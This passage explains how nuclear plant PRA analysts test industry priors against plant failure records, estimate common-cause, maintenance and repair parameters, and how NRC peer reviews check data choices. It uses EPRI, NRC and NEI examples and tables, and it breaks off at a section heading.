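The test is to calculate how often equipment described by the prior would produce a record at least as bad as the plant's. Suppose the prior is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, and the plant's equipment has run for T hours. Analysts take the Poisson probability of k failures in that time and average it over all possible failure rates, weighted by the prior. The result is the negative binomial distribution, which they can build up one term at a time:

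- P(0) = (β/(β + T))^α
- P(k + 1) = P(k) × (α + k)/(k + 1) × T/(β + T)

If the plant has recorded x failures, analysts calculate the probability of x or more failures, known as the tail probability, by adding the terms from P(0) to P(x − 1) and subtracting the sum from 1. EPRI treats a value below 0.05 as strong evidence that the record is inconsistent with the prior. If the plant has had fewer failures than the prior predicts, analysts calculate the probability of x or fewer failures and apply the same limit. The test for failures per demand works the same way, with a beta prior and the binomial distribution.

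One of EPRI's examples covers relief valves that open when they should stay shut. The prior has α = 0.35 and β = 2,896,627 hours, for a mean of 0.12 failures per million hours. The plant recorded five failures in 913,133 hours, or 5.5 per million, which is 45 times the prior mean.

| Failures in 913,133 hours | Probability under the prior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.0023 |
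| 4 | 0.0005 |
| 5 or more | 0.00012 |

If the prior were right for these valves, only about one plant in 8,000 would have a record this bad. EPRI says the analyst must investigate whether the two sets of valves belong to the same population, and that choosing one estimate may be better than combining them.

An analyst who updated anyway would get 1.4 failures per million hours, about a quarter of the plant's observed rate. The posterior's 90 percent range, from about 0.6 to 2.5 per million hours, excludes both the industry mean and the plant's own rate. If the valves' true failure rate were 1.4 per million hours, there would be only a 1 percent chance of five or more failures in the plant's record.

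The compromise is so poor because the update weights the two rates only by hours, no matter how much they disagree, and the prior contributes 76 percent of the hours.

### Narrow priors in the industry averages

In a note to their table of industry averages, Ma and colleagues, citing DA-D4, warn analysts to check that the distributions are consistent with the plant's record before using them as priors. The warning is especially relevant to the distributions they calculated by pooling the whole industry's data, since these can be very narrow. They pooled the data when their usual method, which estimates how plants differ, gave no result or an implausibly wide distribution.

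Air-operated valves have one prior of each kind. The table shows what would happen at an invented plant with two failures of each type in 500 demands, or 4 per 1,000.

| | Fails to open (pooled) | Fails to close (varies by plant) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior α | 50.5 | 0.638 |
| Prior mean per 1,000 demands | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Tail probability of the plant's record | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Posterior mean per 1,000 demands | 0.315 | 0.680 |

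The plant's record is about equally unlikely under both priors and fails both tests. The update more than triples the estimate for failures to close but raises the estimate for failures to open by only 4 percent. An analyst who compared only the estimates before and after the update might conclude that the plant's valves open about as reliably as those at other plants.

### One bad system among seven

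The same test can show whether components at one plant belong in the same group. In another EPRI example, seven systems use the same type of component. System 4 had six failures in 2,000 hours, or 3 per 1,000 hours. The other six systems together had four failures in 9,650 hours, or 0.4 per 1,000.

EPRI first updates a generic prior (α = 1.5, β = 1,160 hours) with the record of the other six systems and tests system 4 against the result. A low tail probability means that system 4 needs its own estimate. EPRI then compares system 4 with the generic prior alone to see whether that prior is a suitable starting point for the separate estimate.

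| System 4 tested against | Tail probability in EPRI's guide | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prior updated with the other six systems | 0.0017 | 0.0024 |
| Generic prior alone | 0.065 | 0.127 |

The printed values are too low, probably because EPRI used Microsoft Excel's negative binomial function, which drops any fraction from α. With α cut from 5.5 to 5, the formula gives 0.0017, and with α cut from 1.5 to 1, it gives 0.064. These results match the printed figures almost exactly.

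Both of EPRI's conclusions hold after the correction. System 4 doesn't belong with the others, and the data give no strong reason to reject the generic prior for it. EPRI still wants engineering arguments for using that prior.

The error could change the outcome in a closer case. If system 4 had failed seven times, the spreadsheet would give 0.041 instead of the exact value of 0.085, and the analyst would reject the generic prior. For the relief valves, Excel would truncate α from 0.35 to zero and return an error. The term-by-term formula avoids both problems and is easy to enter in a spreadsheet.

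The analyst also singled out system 4 because it looked worst, and the worst of seven records will often look bad by chance. Multiplying the tail probability by seven is a simple way to allow for this, and it gives 0.017, still well below 0.05.

Separating system 4 makes a considerable difference to the estimates:

| Failures per 1,000 hours | System 4 | Other six systems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate for all seven | 0.90 | 0.90 |
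| Separate estimates | 2.4 | 0.51 |

EPRI recommends discussing such findings with plant staff because whoever maintains system 4 would also want to know why its components keep failing.

### Programs that give different answers

Two PRA programs can start from the same lognormal prior and the same plant record and produce very different posteriors. Lin and Johnson (2016) compared the two usual methods in *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions*. RISKMAN uses the numerical method, which divides the prior into perhaps 100 bins and updates the probability of each. CAFTA uses the conversion method, which replaces the lognormal with a matching gamma or beta distribution.

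The first four columns below come from Lin and Johnson's examples. The last column gives the probability, calculated directly from their priors, of a record at least as good as the plant's.

| Failure and plant record | Prior mean | Numerical method | Conversion method | Probability of a record this good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby pump fails to start: 1 in 3,451 starts | 3.29 per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 20% |
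| Standby pump fails while running: 0 in 54,888 hours | 34.2 per million hours | 11.8 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Gas turbine fails while running: 0 in 493 hours | 8.48 per 1,000 hours | 1.25 | 0.26 | 32% |

For the gas turbine, the numerical method gives a failure rate nearly five times as high as the conversion method. Lin and Johnson attribute such gaps to plant data that lie near or beyond the end of the prior. In that region the prior gives each value very little probability, so small errors in the bins or the conversion have a large effect. They recommend that all such programs warn users when the data and the prior are incompatible. In the versions they examined, CAFTA showed only the means and variances. RISKMAN showed a graph, but it might not make clear that the data lay beyond the last bin.

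A warning would be useful, but the usual 0.05 limit would not have triggered one in any of these three cases, because all three plant records are quite probable under their priors. For the gas turbine, direct integration of the lognormal prior gives 1.24 failures per 1,000 hours, so the numerical method is practically exact and nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the conversion. The converted prior has an α of only 0.13 and a β of 16 hours, and 493 hours without a failure easily outweigh it. The analyst needs a better calculation in this case, since the prior and the data don't conflict.

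The numerical method can also be inaccurate in extreme cases. Lin and Johnson tested a prior with a mean of 10 failures per million hours against records of a billion hours. The posterior mean was 0.035 per million whether the record contained zero, one or two failures, because the software had put nearly all the probability into the lowest bin. For two failures, that is 17 times the observed rate. DA-D4's check for a single-bin posterior would reveal this, and a prior with more bins at the low end would fix it.

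The methods also disagree when the plant's record is much worse than the prior. After two failures in 1,000 hours, the numerical method gives 196 failures per million hours and the conversion method gives 124. The plant's own rate is 2,000 per million hours, so even the higher estimate is only about a tenth of that. The prior is the main problem here, and changing the software would not help much.

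### How little a short record can show

A short record can pass the test even if the equipment is much worse than average. EPRI's circulating water pumps, with an industry mean of 2.23 failures to start per 1,000 demands, had started 80 times. Under their prior, the probability of at least one failure in 80 starts is 0.15 and the probability of at least two is 0.024, so the pumps would fail the test only if they had two or more failures. Pumps with three times the industry mean failure probability would have only a 10 percent chance of failing the test, and pumps with ten times the mean would still pass almost half the time.

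An unusually good record can be even harder to detect. Many industry priors have an α of 0.5. With such a prior, the probability of a record without failures doesn't fall below the 0.05 limit until the plant has run long enough that the prior's mean failure rate would produce about 200 failures. The prior gives so much probability to very low failure rates that a perfect record is hardly ever surprising.

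The test also has little power when the prior is vague, even if the plant has plenty of data. The motor-driven pumps that failed 35 times in 456,567 hours had about four times the failure rate of their generic prior. EPRI plots the two distributions, finds very little overlap, and questions whether analysts should combine them. But the tail probability is 0.06, so the record narrowly passes. The prior carries only about as much information as a third of a failure, and few records could contradict it. EPRI suggests checking whether the pumps were new or worked in different conditions, which is worth doing even though the record passed.

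The check can also reject a correct prior. In a PRA with 200 updated parameters, up to ten records could fail as too bad by chance, even if every prior were right. For very reliable equipment, a single failure may be enough to fail the check. Under the relief valve prior, one failure in 100,000 hours has a tail probability of about 0.012. Some analysts therefore keep a component in its group if the inconsistency rests on one failure. EPRI points out that when data are sparse, that failure may be the only information available.

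Other tests for inconsistent data have similar limits. EPRI recommends a chi-squared test for outliers and trends, but only when the total count is large. It also describes an NRC study of ruptured steam generator tubes, which can let radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling circuit. American plants had three ruptures from 1987 to 1993 and none from 1994 to 1997. The analysts found that this decline was not statistically significant, and calculated that it would become significant only in 2001 if no more tubes ruptured. They still thought the improvement might be real, because plants had better inspection techniques and control of water chemistry.

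### What to do after a failed test

The first step is to find out whether the conflict is real. The industry prior and the plant's count may use different component boundaries, or someone may have counted degraded valves as failed ones. EPRI recommends that the data analyst review such conflicts with the system's analyst and the person who reports the plant's failures. A timeline of the failures may also help.

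If the data are sound, the plant's equipment may belong in a group of its own, as system 4 did. The analyst must then decide what to do with the industry prior. For the relief valves, that choice matters a great deal:

| Treatment | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| Keep the industry mean | 0.12 |
| Update the industry prior anyway | 1.4 |
| Widen the prior to α = 0.1 with the same mean, then update | 2.9 |
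| Use the plant's data with a Jeffreys prior | 6.0 |

The Jeffreys result is probably the best of these if the valves really are different, because five failures are enough for a usable range of about 2.5 to 11 per million hours. With only one failure, the range would be much wider and the analyst would have more reason to look for a better prior.

Widening the prior gives the plant's data more influence, but it may not remove the conflict. Even with α = 0.1, the tail probability for the relief valves is only 0.0017, because the prior's mean is still far too low. The usual constrained noninformative prior would be worse here than the industry prior, because its α of 0.5 makes it narrower, and the update would give only 1.1 failures per million hours.

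Analysts can also raise the mean of the prior, but they need evidence for the size of the adjustment. *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data* (Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues, 2020), written for the NRC, reviewed an attempt by an owners' group that had little data on some of the portable pumps and generators that plants keep for extreme events. The group's analysts started from failure rates for similar installed equipment, multiplied the means and standard deviations by 4, and then adjusted the variance until the posterior had a range they considered reasonable.

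Gentillon and colleagues found no attempt to validate the factor of 4. They suggested comparing it with the results for portable equipment that had more data. In the five cases in their table with at least ten failures, the portable equipment's mean was between 2.3 and 11 times the installed equipment's, and a factor of 4 was too low in four of the five.

Gentillon and colleagues objected more strongly to tuning the prior by looking at the posterior. The plant data then affect the estimate twice, through the choice of prior and again through the update. They said analysts who dislike a posterior can collect more data but shouldn't go back and change the prior.

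This is a problem for an analyst who widens a prior after a failed consistency test, because the plant's record prompted the change. The analyst needs a reason that would hold whatever the failure count had been, such as a different fluid in the pipes or a valve design that the industry data don't cover. Gentillon and colleagues accept that a broad prior is more likely to be useful when different mechanisms cause the failures in the plant and industry data.

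Analysts may also want to keep the prior and explain away the failures. EPRI warns that justifications for this are easy to find in hindsight. Suppose analysts attribute some of the five relief valve failures to a bad batch of springs that the plant has since replaced. If they remove three failures, the record still fails the test, at 0.015. If they remove four, it passes, at 0.09, and the updated estimate falls to 0.35 per million hours, one-fifteenth of the rate the plant observed.

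The springs may have caused four failures, but as with the generators' starting relays, the analyst needs evidence about both the old parts and the new ones. It also helps to ask whether anyone would have looked for bad springs if the valves had performed well. EPRI advises analysts to consider how important the component is and the effect of including or excluding the data. If the relief valves matter to the plant's risk, the analyst can run the model with both 0.35 and 6.0 failures per million hours to see whether the choice changes the decision.

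## Parameters that follow different rules

DA-D1 suits component failure rates, for which a plant has some evidence of its own and the industry has much more. The balance between plant and industry evidence is different for other parameters. A plant may lose its normal water supply once or twice a decade, but it could run for thousands of years before one fault disables both standby pumps. The hours its pumps spend in maintenance are in its logs and depend on its own practices. The standard has separate requirements for these parameters.

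| Parameter | Main evidence | Use of the other source |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of common initiating events | Plant and industry combined | |
| Frequency of rare initiating events | Industry | The plant's record barely changes the estimate |
| Share of failures with a common cause | Industry | Plant events serve as a check |
| Time out of service for testing and maintenance | Plant | Industry figures are a fallback |
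| Chance of a repair in time | Plant | Industry repairs fill the gaps |

Plant-specific evidence gets more weight when the plant's own practices determine a parameter's value, and industry evidence gets more weight when the event would rarely occur at a single plant.

### Initiating events

Initiating events are easier to count than most component failures, because an unplanned reactor shutdown is hard to overlook and the owner reports it to the NRC. EPRI advises analysts to combine the latest plant events with the latest industry figures by Bayesian updating. IE-C4 ("IE" stands for initiating event) requires them to justify the prior at every Capability Category.

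Suppose the industry prior for losing the normal water supply is equivalent to one event in nine years of operation, and the two-pump reactor has lost its supply twice in its own nine years. The posterior mean is three events in 18 years, or 0.167 per year of operation. With no losses it would have been 0.056, a third as high. By comparison, ten years of pump tests could hardly distinguish a good pump from a mediocre one.

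These figures are per year of operation, but IE-C5 requires frequencies per calendar year, which include the time the reactor is shut down. The NRC's thresholds for changes in risk also use calendar years. If the plant runs 90 percent of the time, 0.167 per year of operation becomes 0.15 per calendar year.

Whether analysts need this conversion for plant data depends on when the event can happen. EPRI gives the example of a plant that ran 90 percent of the time for ten years and had three events:

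| Type of event | Per year of operation | Per calendar year, at power only |
|---|---|---|
| Can happen at any time, such as losing an electrical bus | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Can happen only at power, such as a turbine trip | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Industry figures are normally per year of operation, so analysts must multiply them by the fraction of time their plant runs. If a plant runs 90 percent of the time, an unadjusted industry figure is 11 percent too high. One peer review found that a plant's analysts had not made this adjustment. EPRI acknowledges that the requirement "has come under protest", but warns that reviewers will mark it as not met if analysts ignore it.

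The standard illustrates the weighting with an electrical bus, which distributes power to a group of equipment. The bus fails once in 10 million hours, and the plant is at power 90 percent of the time:

1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour × 8,760 hours × 0.90 = 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

The NRC staff cautioned that the example assumes the hourly rate applies at power. When initiating event frequencies differ between operating states, analysts should use only the contribution from events at power. If half of all bus failures happened during the 10 percent of the time the plant was shut down, perhaps because of work on the electrical system, the correct frequency would be 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, and the standard's calculation would overstate it by 80 percent.

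### Rare initiating events and those peculiar to a plant

For loss-of-coolant accidents, in which the reactor's cooling circuit breaks or leaks, EPRI says analysts mostly use industry estimates unchanged. A plant's record could add very little. If the prior for a rare event has α = 0.5 and a mean of one event in 10,000 years, forty years without the event would lower the estimate by less than 1 percent. If analysts discarded the industry estimate and updated a Jeffreys prior with the same record, they would estimate one event in 80 years.

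Analysts still have to check that industry events could happen at their plant. For losses of grid power, EPRI suggests asking whether ice storms matter in Florida or hurricanes in the Midwest. The plant's equipment also matters, since the failure of one transformer may cut off all outside power at a plant with only one but not at a plant with two. Analysts may therefore have to read the original event reports and reclassify some events before they calculate a frequency.

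Some initiating events depend so much on a plant's design that no industry frequency applies. Analysts can then build a fault tree for the event and calculate its frequency from component failures. In a question to EPRI, the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse pointed out that counting a full year of exposure for common-cause failures in the tree can give a frequency above the industry average for losing the whole system. An average repair time would allow a shorter exposure, but most plants lack the data to calculate one. EPRI left this problem to a separate guide.

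Under IE-C12, analysts compare their results with generic sources and explain any differences, which would reveal such a discrepancy. The NRC staff added an early edition of the industry averages as an example of an acceptable source. The comparison is most useful for frequencies from fault trees. If analysts used the industry average as their prior, comparing the posterior with that average mainly shows how far the plant's record has moved the estimate.

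### Common-cause failures

Causes of common-cause failures include maintenance errors and debris in the water. The NRC's database of these events also includes degraded components and components with faults that would have made them fail on demand.

Even with this broad definition, such events are rare. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 at American plants from 2017 to 2020, only two of which were complete failures. With about 95 reactors in operation, that is roughly one event per reactor every 30 years across all types of equipment.

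DA-D5 lists four acceptable models at Category II and lets analysts justify another. One of the four is the alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses. For a pair of pumps, it divides failure events into those that affect one pump and those that affect both:

- α₁ = events in which one pump fails / all failure events
- α₂ = events in which both pumps fail from the same cause / all failure events

The industry estimate of α₂ for motor-driven pumps that fail to start is 0.0107, so about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps. The two-pump reactor's pumps fail to start 2 times per 1,000 demands from all causes. If staff test the pumps at different times, the model gives:

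- Both fail independently: (0.9893 × 0.002)² = 3.9 per million demands
- One cause disables both: 0.0107 × 0.002 = 21.4 per million demands

The common cause is more than five times as likely as two independent failures. If the plant loses its normal water supply once in ten years, the common cause adds 2.1 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. The whole sequence contributed 0.9 when the model treated the pumps as independent.

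The plant could not estimate α₂ from its own record. At 21.4 common-cause failures per million demands and one test a month, it would wait almost 4,000 years on average before both pumps failed to start from a common cause. But plant evidence affects the result through the pumps' total failure probability. If a poor record raised that probability from 2 to 4 per 1,000, the common-cause probability would double too, even if the two pumps had never failed together. This calculation assumes that the common-cause share is the same for reliable and unreliable pumps, which the plant has no practical way to check.

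Adding pumps of the same kind improves reliability less than one might expect, because a single cause can disable them all. In EPRI's example, three pumps each have a failure probability of 2 per 1,000. A single cause disables all three about 20 times per million demands, while three independent failures would coincide 8 times per billion.

### Applying industry fractions to one plant

The formula for common-cause failures also depends on how staff test the pumps. If one of 100 failure events disables both pumps, staff who always test the pumps together find 101 failed pumps, two of them from the common-cause event. Staff who test one pump at a time, and check the other only after a failure, find the common cause in one of 100 failed tests. For the two-pump reactor, the probability of a common-cause failure is 21.4 per million demands with separate tests and 42.3 with simultaneous ones.

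EPRI says that assuming simultaneous tests gives a "slightly higher" result for most terms, but for two pumps it almost doubles the result. EPRI bases the choice of formula on the plant's own test schedule, whereas an NRC training presentation bases it on the tests that produced the data. The NRC's models assume separate tests throughout. An analyst whose plant tests both pumps together could therefore justify either result, and should record which formula they used.

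Analysts also use plant knowledge to decide which components could fail together. EPRI's criteria for grouping components include having the same function, operating conditions and maintenance practices. Two identical valves may not belong in the same group if one is normally open and the other normally closed.

DA-D6 requires the industry parameters to be consistent with the plant's experience and component boundaries. In one peer review, the reviewers found no sign that analysts had compared the parameters with the plant's experience. Usually the plant's events either support the industry figures or are irrelevant. In an EPRI example, analysts excluded an event in which thermal binding made a valve stick, because no other valve had the problem. Analysts have to document such exclusions, since discarding even one genuine common-cause failure could remove all of a plant's evidence.

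The industry figures may combine equipment that is too different. When Ma and colleagues estimated a separate prior for each component type, the means for pumps and generators were about 40 to 70 percent lower than those of the generic prior, while the means for strainers were two to three times higher. After they updated the priors with the failure data, the pump estimates were still 10 to 70 percent lower than with the generic prior. A reduction of that size would lower the two-pump reactor's common-cause contribution from 2.1 to between 0.6 and 1.9 accidents per million reactor-years. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory plan to use component-specific priors in their next update, which will cover 2011 to 2025.

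Narrower categories need more data, but the number of events is falling. American plants had 32.8 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. This is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that estimation will become harder and may need a new method.

Using the figures for equipment at two neighbouring reactors is also a problem, because the data come from failures within single reactors. Ma and colleagues report a concern that the link between equipment at different reactors is usually weaker. They plan a separate study of diesel generators, cooling water pumps and strainers.

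### Time out of service for testing and maintenance

A pump that staff have taken apart for maintenance cannot start, however reliable it is. PRA analysts call the fraction of time a component is out of service its unavailability:

Unavailability = hours out of service / hours in which the plant needs the component

Plant records are the main evidence for how much time equipment spends out of service, because each plant decides how often to service its equipment and how long each outage lasts. EPRI recommends starting with the records that plants keep under the NRC's maintenance rule. In its sample log, equipment was out of service for 210 of 13,128 hours, or 1.6 percent. One 144-hour outage accounts for more than two-thirds of those 210 hours.

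EPRI advises choosing a period long enough to include infrequent maintenance but recent enough to reflect current practice. The sample log covers only 18 months. If the long outage was an overhaul that happens every five years, spreading it over five years would lower the unavailability estimate to 0.8 percent. Leaving it out would lower the estimate to 0.5 percent.

The choice matters a great deal for the two-pump reactor. The table is based on the assumptions that both pumps have the same unavailability, that staff never do maintenance on both at the same time, and that the pump in service has a 3 in 1,000 chance of failing.

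| Treatment of the long outage | Unavailability of each pump | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years with one pump out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Count it within 18 months | 1.6% | 9.6 |
| Spread it over five years | 0.8% | 5.0 |
| Leave it out | 0.5% | 3.0 |

Even the lowest figure exceeds the 2.1 accidents from common-cause failures to start. An analyst could learn more about the plant's risk from its maintenance schedule than from spending weeks refining the pumps' failure rates.

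If the start and finish times in the records are unreliable, DA-C13 requires analysts to interview knowledgeable plant staff about outages that significantly affect risk. For this parameter, the standard ranks the informed recollections of staff above an industry average. One team used industry figures for equipment without maintenance records. Peer reviewers accepted this for Category I because the figures were conservative, but not for Category II because the team had not interviewed anyone. The plant replied that staff had been unable to give reliable estimates, but admitted that it had documented the conversations poorly.

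Analysts also have to exclude equipment outages during shutdown from a model of the reactor at power. In another peer review, the diesel generators' unavailability during shutdown was five to ten times the value at power. Plants schedule long maintenance jobs when the reactor is off, so including those outages could make a sensible maintenance plan look dangerous.

A test doesn't count as an outage if the equipment would return to service automatically when the plant needed it, or if an operator could restore it promptly with a few simple steps from a written procedure. If a pump is unusable because its cooling system is under maintenance, then under DA-C12 the outage counts only against the cooling system, because counting it against both would overstate the risk.

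DA-C14 covers planned, recurring work that takes redundant equipment out of service at the same time. If staff at the two-pump reactor had both pumps out for one hour a year, that hour would contribute 11 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. EPRI found few recurring overlaps in one plant's records, and most involved two components and occurred once in three years. Analysts could not find an overlap from an industry average for each pump, so they need to check the plant's maintenance schedule or ask the people who plan it.

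### Repairs during an accident

If both standby pumps fail, staff may be able to repair one before the fuel overheats. A model that includes this possibility gives a lower CDF, so analysts need evidence for it. The NRC staff found no commonly used way of estimating the chance of repair except from records of past repairs.

How quickly a plant repairs a pump depends on its own staff, tools and spare parts, which favours using plant evidence. But reliable pumps rarely need major repairs, so the plant may have only a few examples. The NRC's amendment to DA-C15 addresses both problems by letting industry experience supplement the plant's repair data but not replace it. Under the published wording, an owner with a poor repair record could have used the industry's better one instead.

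Under DA-D9, the estimated chance of a late repair must take account of the accident sequence, because some sequences leave staff much more time than others. Suppose the two-pump reactor's staff have made two comparable pump repairs, which took 5 and 40 hours. The industry has recorded 50, of which three took less than 2 hours and 20 took less than 10. These numbers are invented:

| Time before core damage | Repairs too late, plant record | Repairs too late, industry record |
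|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 100% | 94% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 60% |

The plant's 50 percent is based on two repairs, and one more slow repair would raise it to 67 percent. The industry figure is steadier but may include plants with larger workshops or better stocks of parts. A single average repair time would hide the table's main result, that repair offers little protection in the faster accident.

Ordinary maintenance records are also an imperfect guide to emergency repairs. EPRI notes that staff may finish a repair some time before they declare the equipment back in service, so logged times can be too long. But a mechanic working during an accident might face darkness, heat or radiation that a routine job would not involve.

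Analysts face a similar problem when they use industry data on how long plants take to regain power from the grid. Another plant may have recovered quickly by switching to a backup line that the analysts' own plant doesn't have. EPRI suggests leaving out that event or using the time until the normal supply returned.

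## How peer reviewers check data choices, and when to update again

Two competent analysts can read the same maintenance log and get failure rates that differ by a factor of two, so someone outside the team needs to check how they made their choices. For a PRA that supports a request to the NRC, most of this checking happens in a peer review. Reviewers follow the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide, NEI 17-07. The NRC endorsed Revision 2 of the guide in full in 2020.

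Anderson (2018) sent the NRC an earlier draft of the guide in *Execution of the subset of issues from the standard important to TSTF-505*. The endorsed version may differ in places, but the draft describes the procedure in detail, and in comments still in its margins, the NRC is unusually frank about how earlier reviews had gone.

### A week of reading and a week on site

Before the reviewers arrive, the owner does a self-assessment. For each supporting requirement (SR), it states which Capability Category the PRA meets, why, and where to find the evidence. The reviewers start from this but can ask for any other document. They spend about a week reading and then a week on site, where they question the plant's PRA staff, inspect the plant if necessary and ask for extra runs of the model.

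A full review needs at least five people, and the draft recommends five to eight. The leader should have at least ten years of experience with nuclear PRAs. The other members need five years in nuclear plants or PRA, including three in PRA or the area they are reviewing, and should have worked on at least one PRA of the same type. In a narrower review, one expert can review all of the data analysis.

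The NRC says nobody should review work that they or their immediate supervisor performed or supervised. This still allows the plant's owner to use staff from its other plants, or a contractor who is doing different work for it. The draft accepts such reviewers because it is hard to find people who are completely independent and also have the necessary expertise. The owner also approves every member of the review team.

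### How reviewers grade a data requirement

The reviewers assign a Capability Category to each SR, or mark it as not met or not applicable. For DA-D1, they might pick several significant basic events and check where each prior came from, whether the plant's failures and demands are in the calculation, and whether the analysts did the update correctly. The whole team then has to agree on the grade.

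Reviewers record problems and other comments as facts and observations (F&Os). The draft has four types, shown here with invented examples:

| Type of F&O | Meaning | Example from data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The owner has to address the problem for the PRA to be technically adequate | Analysts did not update the estimates for pumps without failures |
| Suggestion | A desirable change that should barely affect the results | Replace one accepted common-cause model with a more widely used one |
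| Best practice | Something other plants might want to copy | A log that gives a reason for every excluded failure |
| Unreviewed analysis method | The team could not evaluate a method | A new way of estimating common-cause failures |

An NRC commenter wrote in the margin that they had never seen a team use the last type, and suspected that experts find it hard to admit they can't review a method.

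A team should always write a finding when an SR is not met, but it can also write one when an SR is met. Suppose the analysts updated 195 parameters correctly and overlooked five. Under the NRC's rule for isolated mistakes, DA-D1 is met, and the reviewers would write a finding about the five. If the analysts had skipped the update for every component without a failure, the omission would be systematic and DA-D1 would not be met. Anderson's draft similarly calls for a "preponderance of evidence" before a team fails an SR.

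Either way, the owner has to resolve every instance. If one of the five overlooked parameters belongs to a valve that is irrelevant to the request, a short explanation may be enough. But the next request might depend on that valve, and the owner would then have to address the parameter.

The draft calls peer review a sampling process, and the NRC staff objected several times that reviewers must look at every supporting requirement. Both can be true, since a team can examine every requirement but only some of the parameters it applies to. Suppose a PRA has 200 parameters and a reviewer checks 20 at random. If the analysts mishandled 100 parameters, the reviewer is almost certain to notice, but if they mishandled ten, the reviewer has about a one in three chance of seeing none of them.

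Reviewers who check a sample of parameters are likely to find systematic omissions but likely to miss isolated mistakes, which may affect the one generator on which a decision depends. They can reduce this risk by choosing the parameters with the highest importance measures instead of selecting them at random.

### What reviewers and NRC staff have found

Several of the peer review findings that EPRI collected concern errors that made plants look worse than they were, such as counting demands only from scheduled tests. Reviewers have reason to object even to errors on the side of caution, because an inflated failure rate can hide other significant events.

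Leaving out failures makes a plant look better than it is. *Summary of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Observations* (Zoulis, 2023) describes the clearest example, which comes from NRC staff visits to eight plants. The visits were voluntary and were not inspections. Teams of four usually spent a week reviewing how each plant's owner kept its PRA up to date.

At one plant, the PRA's data notebook from June 2020 listed no failures for two backup diesel generators, but the industry's shared database listed one for the same period. The PRA engineers had collected failures for the notebook by surveying the engineers responsible for each system. The team then checked the plant's main emergency generators and found a larger gap, with two failures in the notebook and six in the database.

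The correct count may be lower than six, because the database entries were functional failures under the maintenance rule, and some of these may not count as failures in a PRA. The NRC team objected that the analysts had left entries out without recording why. If all six did count, the plant's observed failure rate would be three times as high, and the chance of two generators failing independently would be nine times as high. Combining the plant's data with an industry prior would reduce these differences. The owner entered both discrepancies in its corrective action programme for further evaluation.

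The PRA's model of the backup generators had another problem. Their controller connects them to the plant only when both are running, so operators must override it to use one alone. The PRA treated one generator as enough, but it left out the chance that operators would fail to override the controller and the chance that the controller itself would fail. It would therefore have overestimated the reliability of this power source even with perfect data on the generators themselves.

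In another case, the owner had not updated its data since 2016, when it used plant records from January 2010 to January 2016 and industry figures from 2010. It had put off the next update because its staff were busy introducing two new risk-informed programmes, and it argued that data updates usually have little effect on the model. One of those programmes, which sorts equipment by its importance to safety, falls under a regulation requiring a PRA update at least every two refuelling outages. American plants usually refuel every 18 or 24 months, which means an update at least every three or four years.

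### Closing a finding

An owner can use the PRA while peer-review findings are still open if it explains, in each request, what it has done about the relevant ones. These explanations were often poor. In 2014, the NRC listed some of the problems: owners described the finding incompletely, merely noted that they disagreed with the reviewers, or did not check whether the same error occurred elsewhere. No explicit guidance on closing findings existed at the time, so the NRC accepted a new peer review as a way to close them.

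Looking for the same error elsewhere matters. In the case of the generators, the NRC team would not have found the gap of four if it had stopped at the one missing failure.

Owners can now ask an independent team to decide whether they have resolved a finding. If the team follows the process in NEI 17-07 and closes the finding, the NRC staff no longer need to examine the correction in depth, though they may observe the team or audit its report. The assessment is optional, and Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody (2020), in *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3 Briefing*, told the NRC's advisory committee that the staff agreed owners should weigh its costs against its benefits.

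*Summary of July 19, 2019, Public Meeting with Nuclear Energy Institute* (Miller, 2019) reports that NRC staff who observed earlier closure teams were concerned that some teams had closed findings against the older edition of the standard that the original reviewers had used. Industry representatives said the guidance allowed this and it was the most workable approach. The NRC staff disagreed and said owners who relied on editions from before 2009 would have to provide extra justification in their requests.

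The staff also saw teams mixing closure with new peer reviews. Which one is needed depends on how the analysts fix the problem. If they add failures they had missed, a closure team can check the new count. If they adopt Bayesian updating for the first time, that is a new method and needs its own peer review. NRC wants that review to cover more than the SR with the finding. After a finding on DA-D1, for example, it would cover every applicable requirement in the DA-D group.

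### When a requirement is still unmet

NRC asks the owner to explain in each request how it resolved the relevant peer review findings. If the PRA still doesn't meet a requirement, the owner can submit the request anyway but has to justify the gap, usually with a sensitivity study.

For example, suppose the owner of the two-pump reactor wants to take one pump out of service for an extra day a year, and the analysts have used the industry average of 2 failures per 1,000 starts without updating it. The reviewers write a finding under DA-D1. The increase in CDF stays below one per million reactor-years only if the remaining pump fails fewer than about 2.65 times per 1,000 starts. A sensitivity study that doubled the industry average would give an increase of 1.4 per million reactor-years, which is over that limit, so it would show that the finding matters.

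The owner would do better to carry out the update. Assume a prior with α = 0.5 and a mean of 2 per 1,000, and the two pumps' combined record of 240 starts:

| Treatment | Failures to start per 1,000 demands | Added core damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Industry average without an update | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| Update with no failures | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Update with one failure | 3.1 | 1.11 |

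With no failures on record, the update resolves the finding and makes the request easier to approve. A single failure would push the increase over the threshold, and the owner might then offer to shorten the outage or take other precautions. If the finding had concerned equipment unrelated to this request, such as a fan in another building, a sensitivity study would have been enough.

When the NRC staff can't tell from the written record whether a requirement is met, the NRC generally sends the owner a formal request for additional information. Peer review practice has sometimes made these requests necessary. Anderson's draft allowed owners to ask for a review against Category I only. The review team would then not have to write an F&O about a requirement that was met at Category I but not at Category II. An NRC commenter objected that the same practice in fire PRA reviews had forced the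 staff to ask applicants for a list of every requirement met only at Category I.

### An industry that reviews itself

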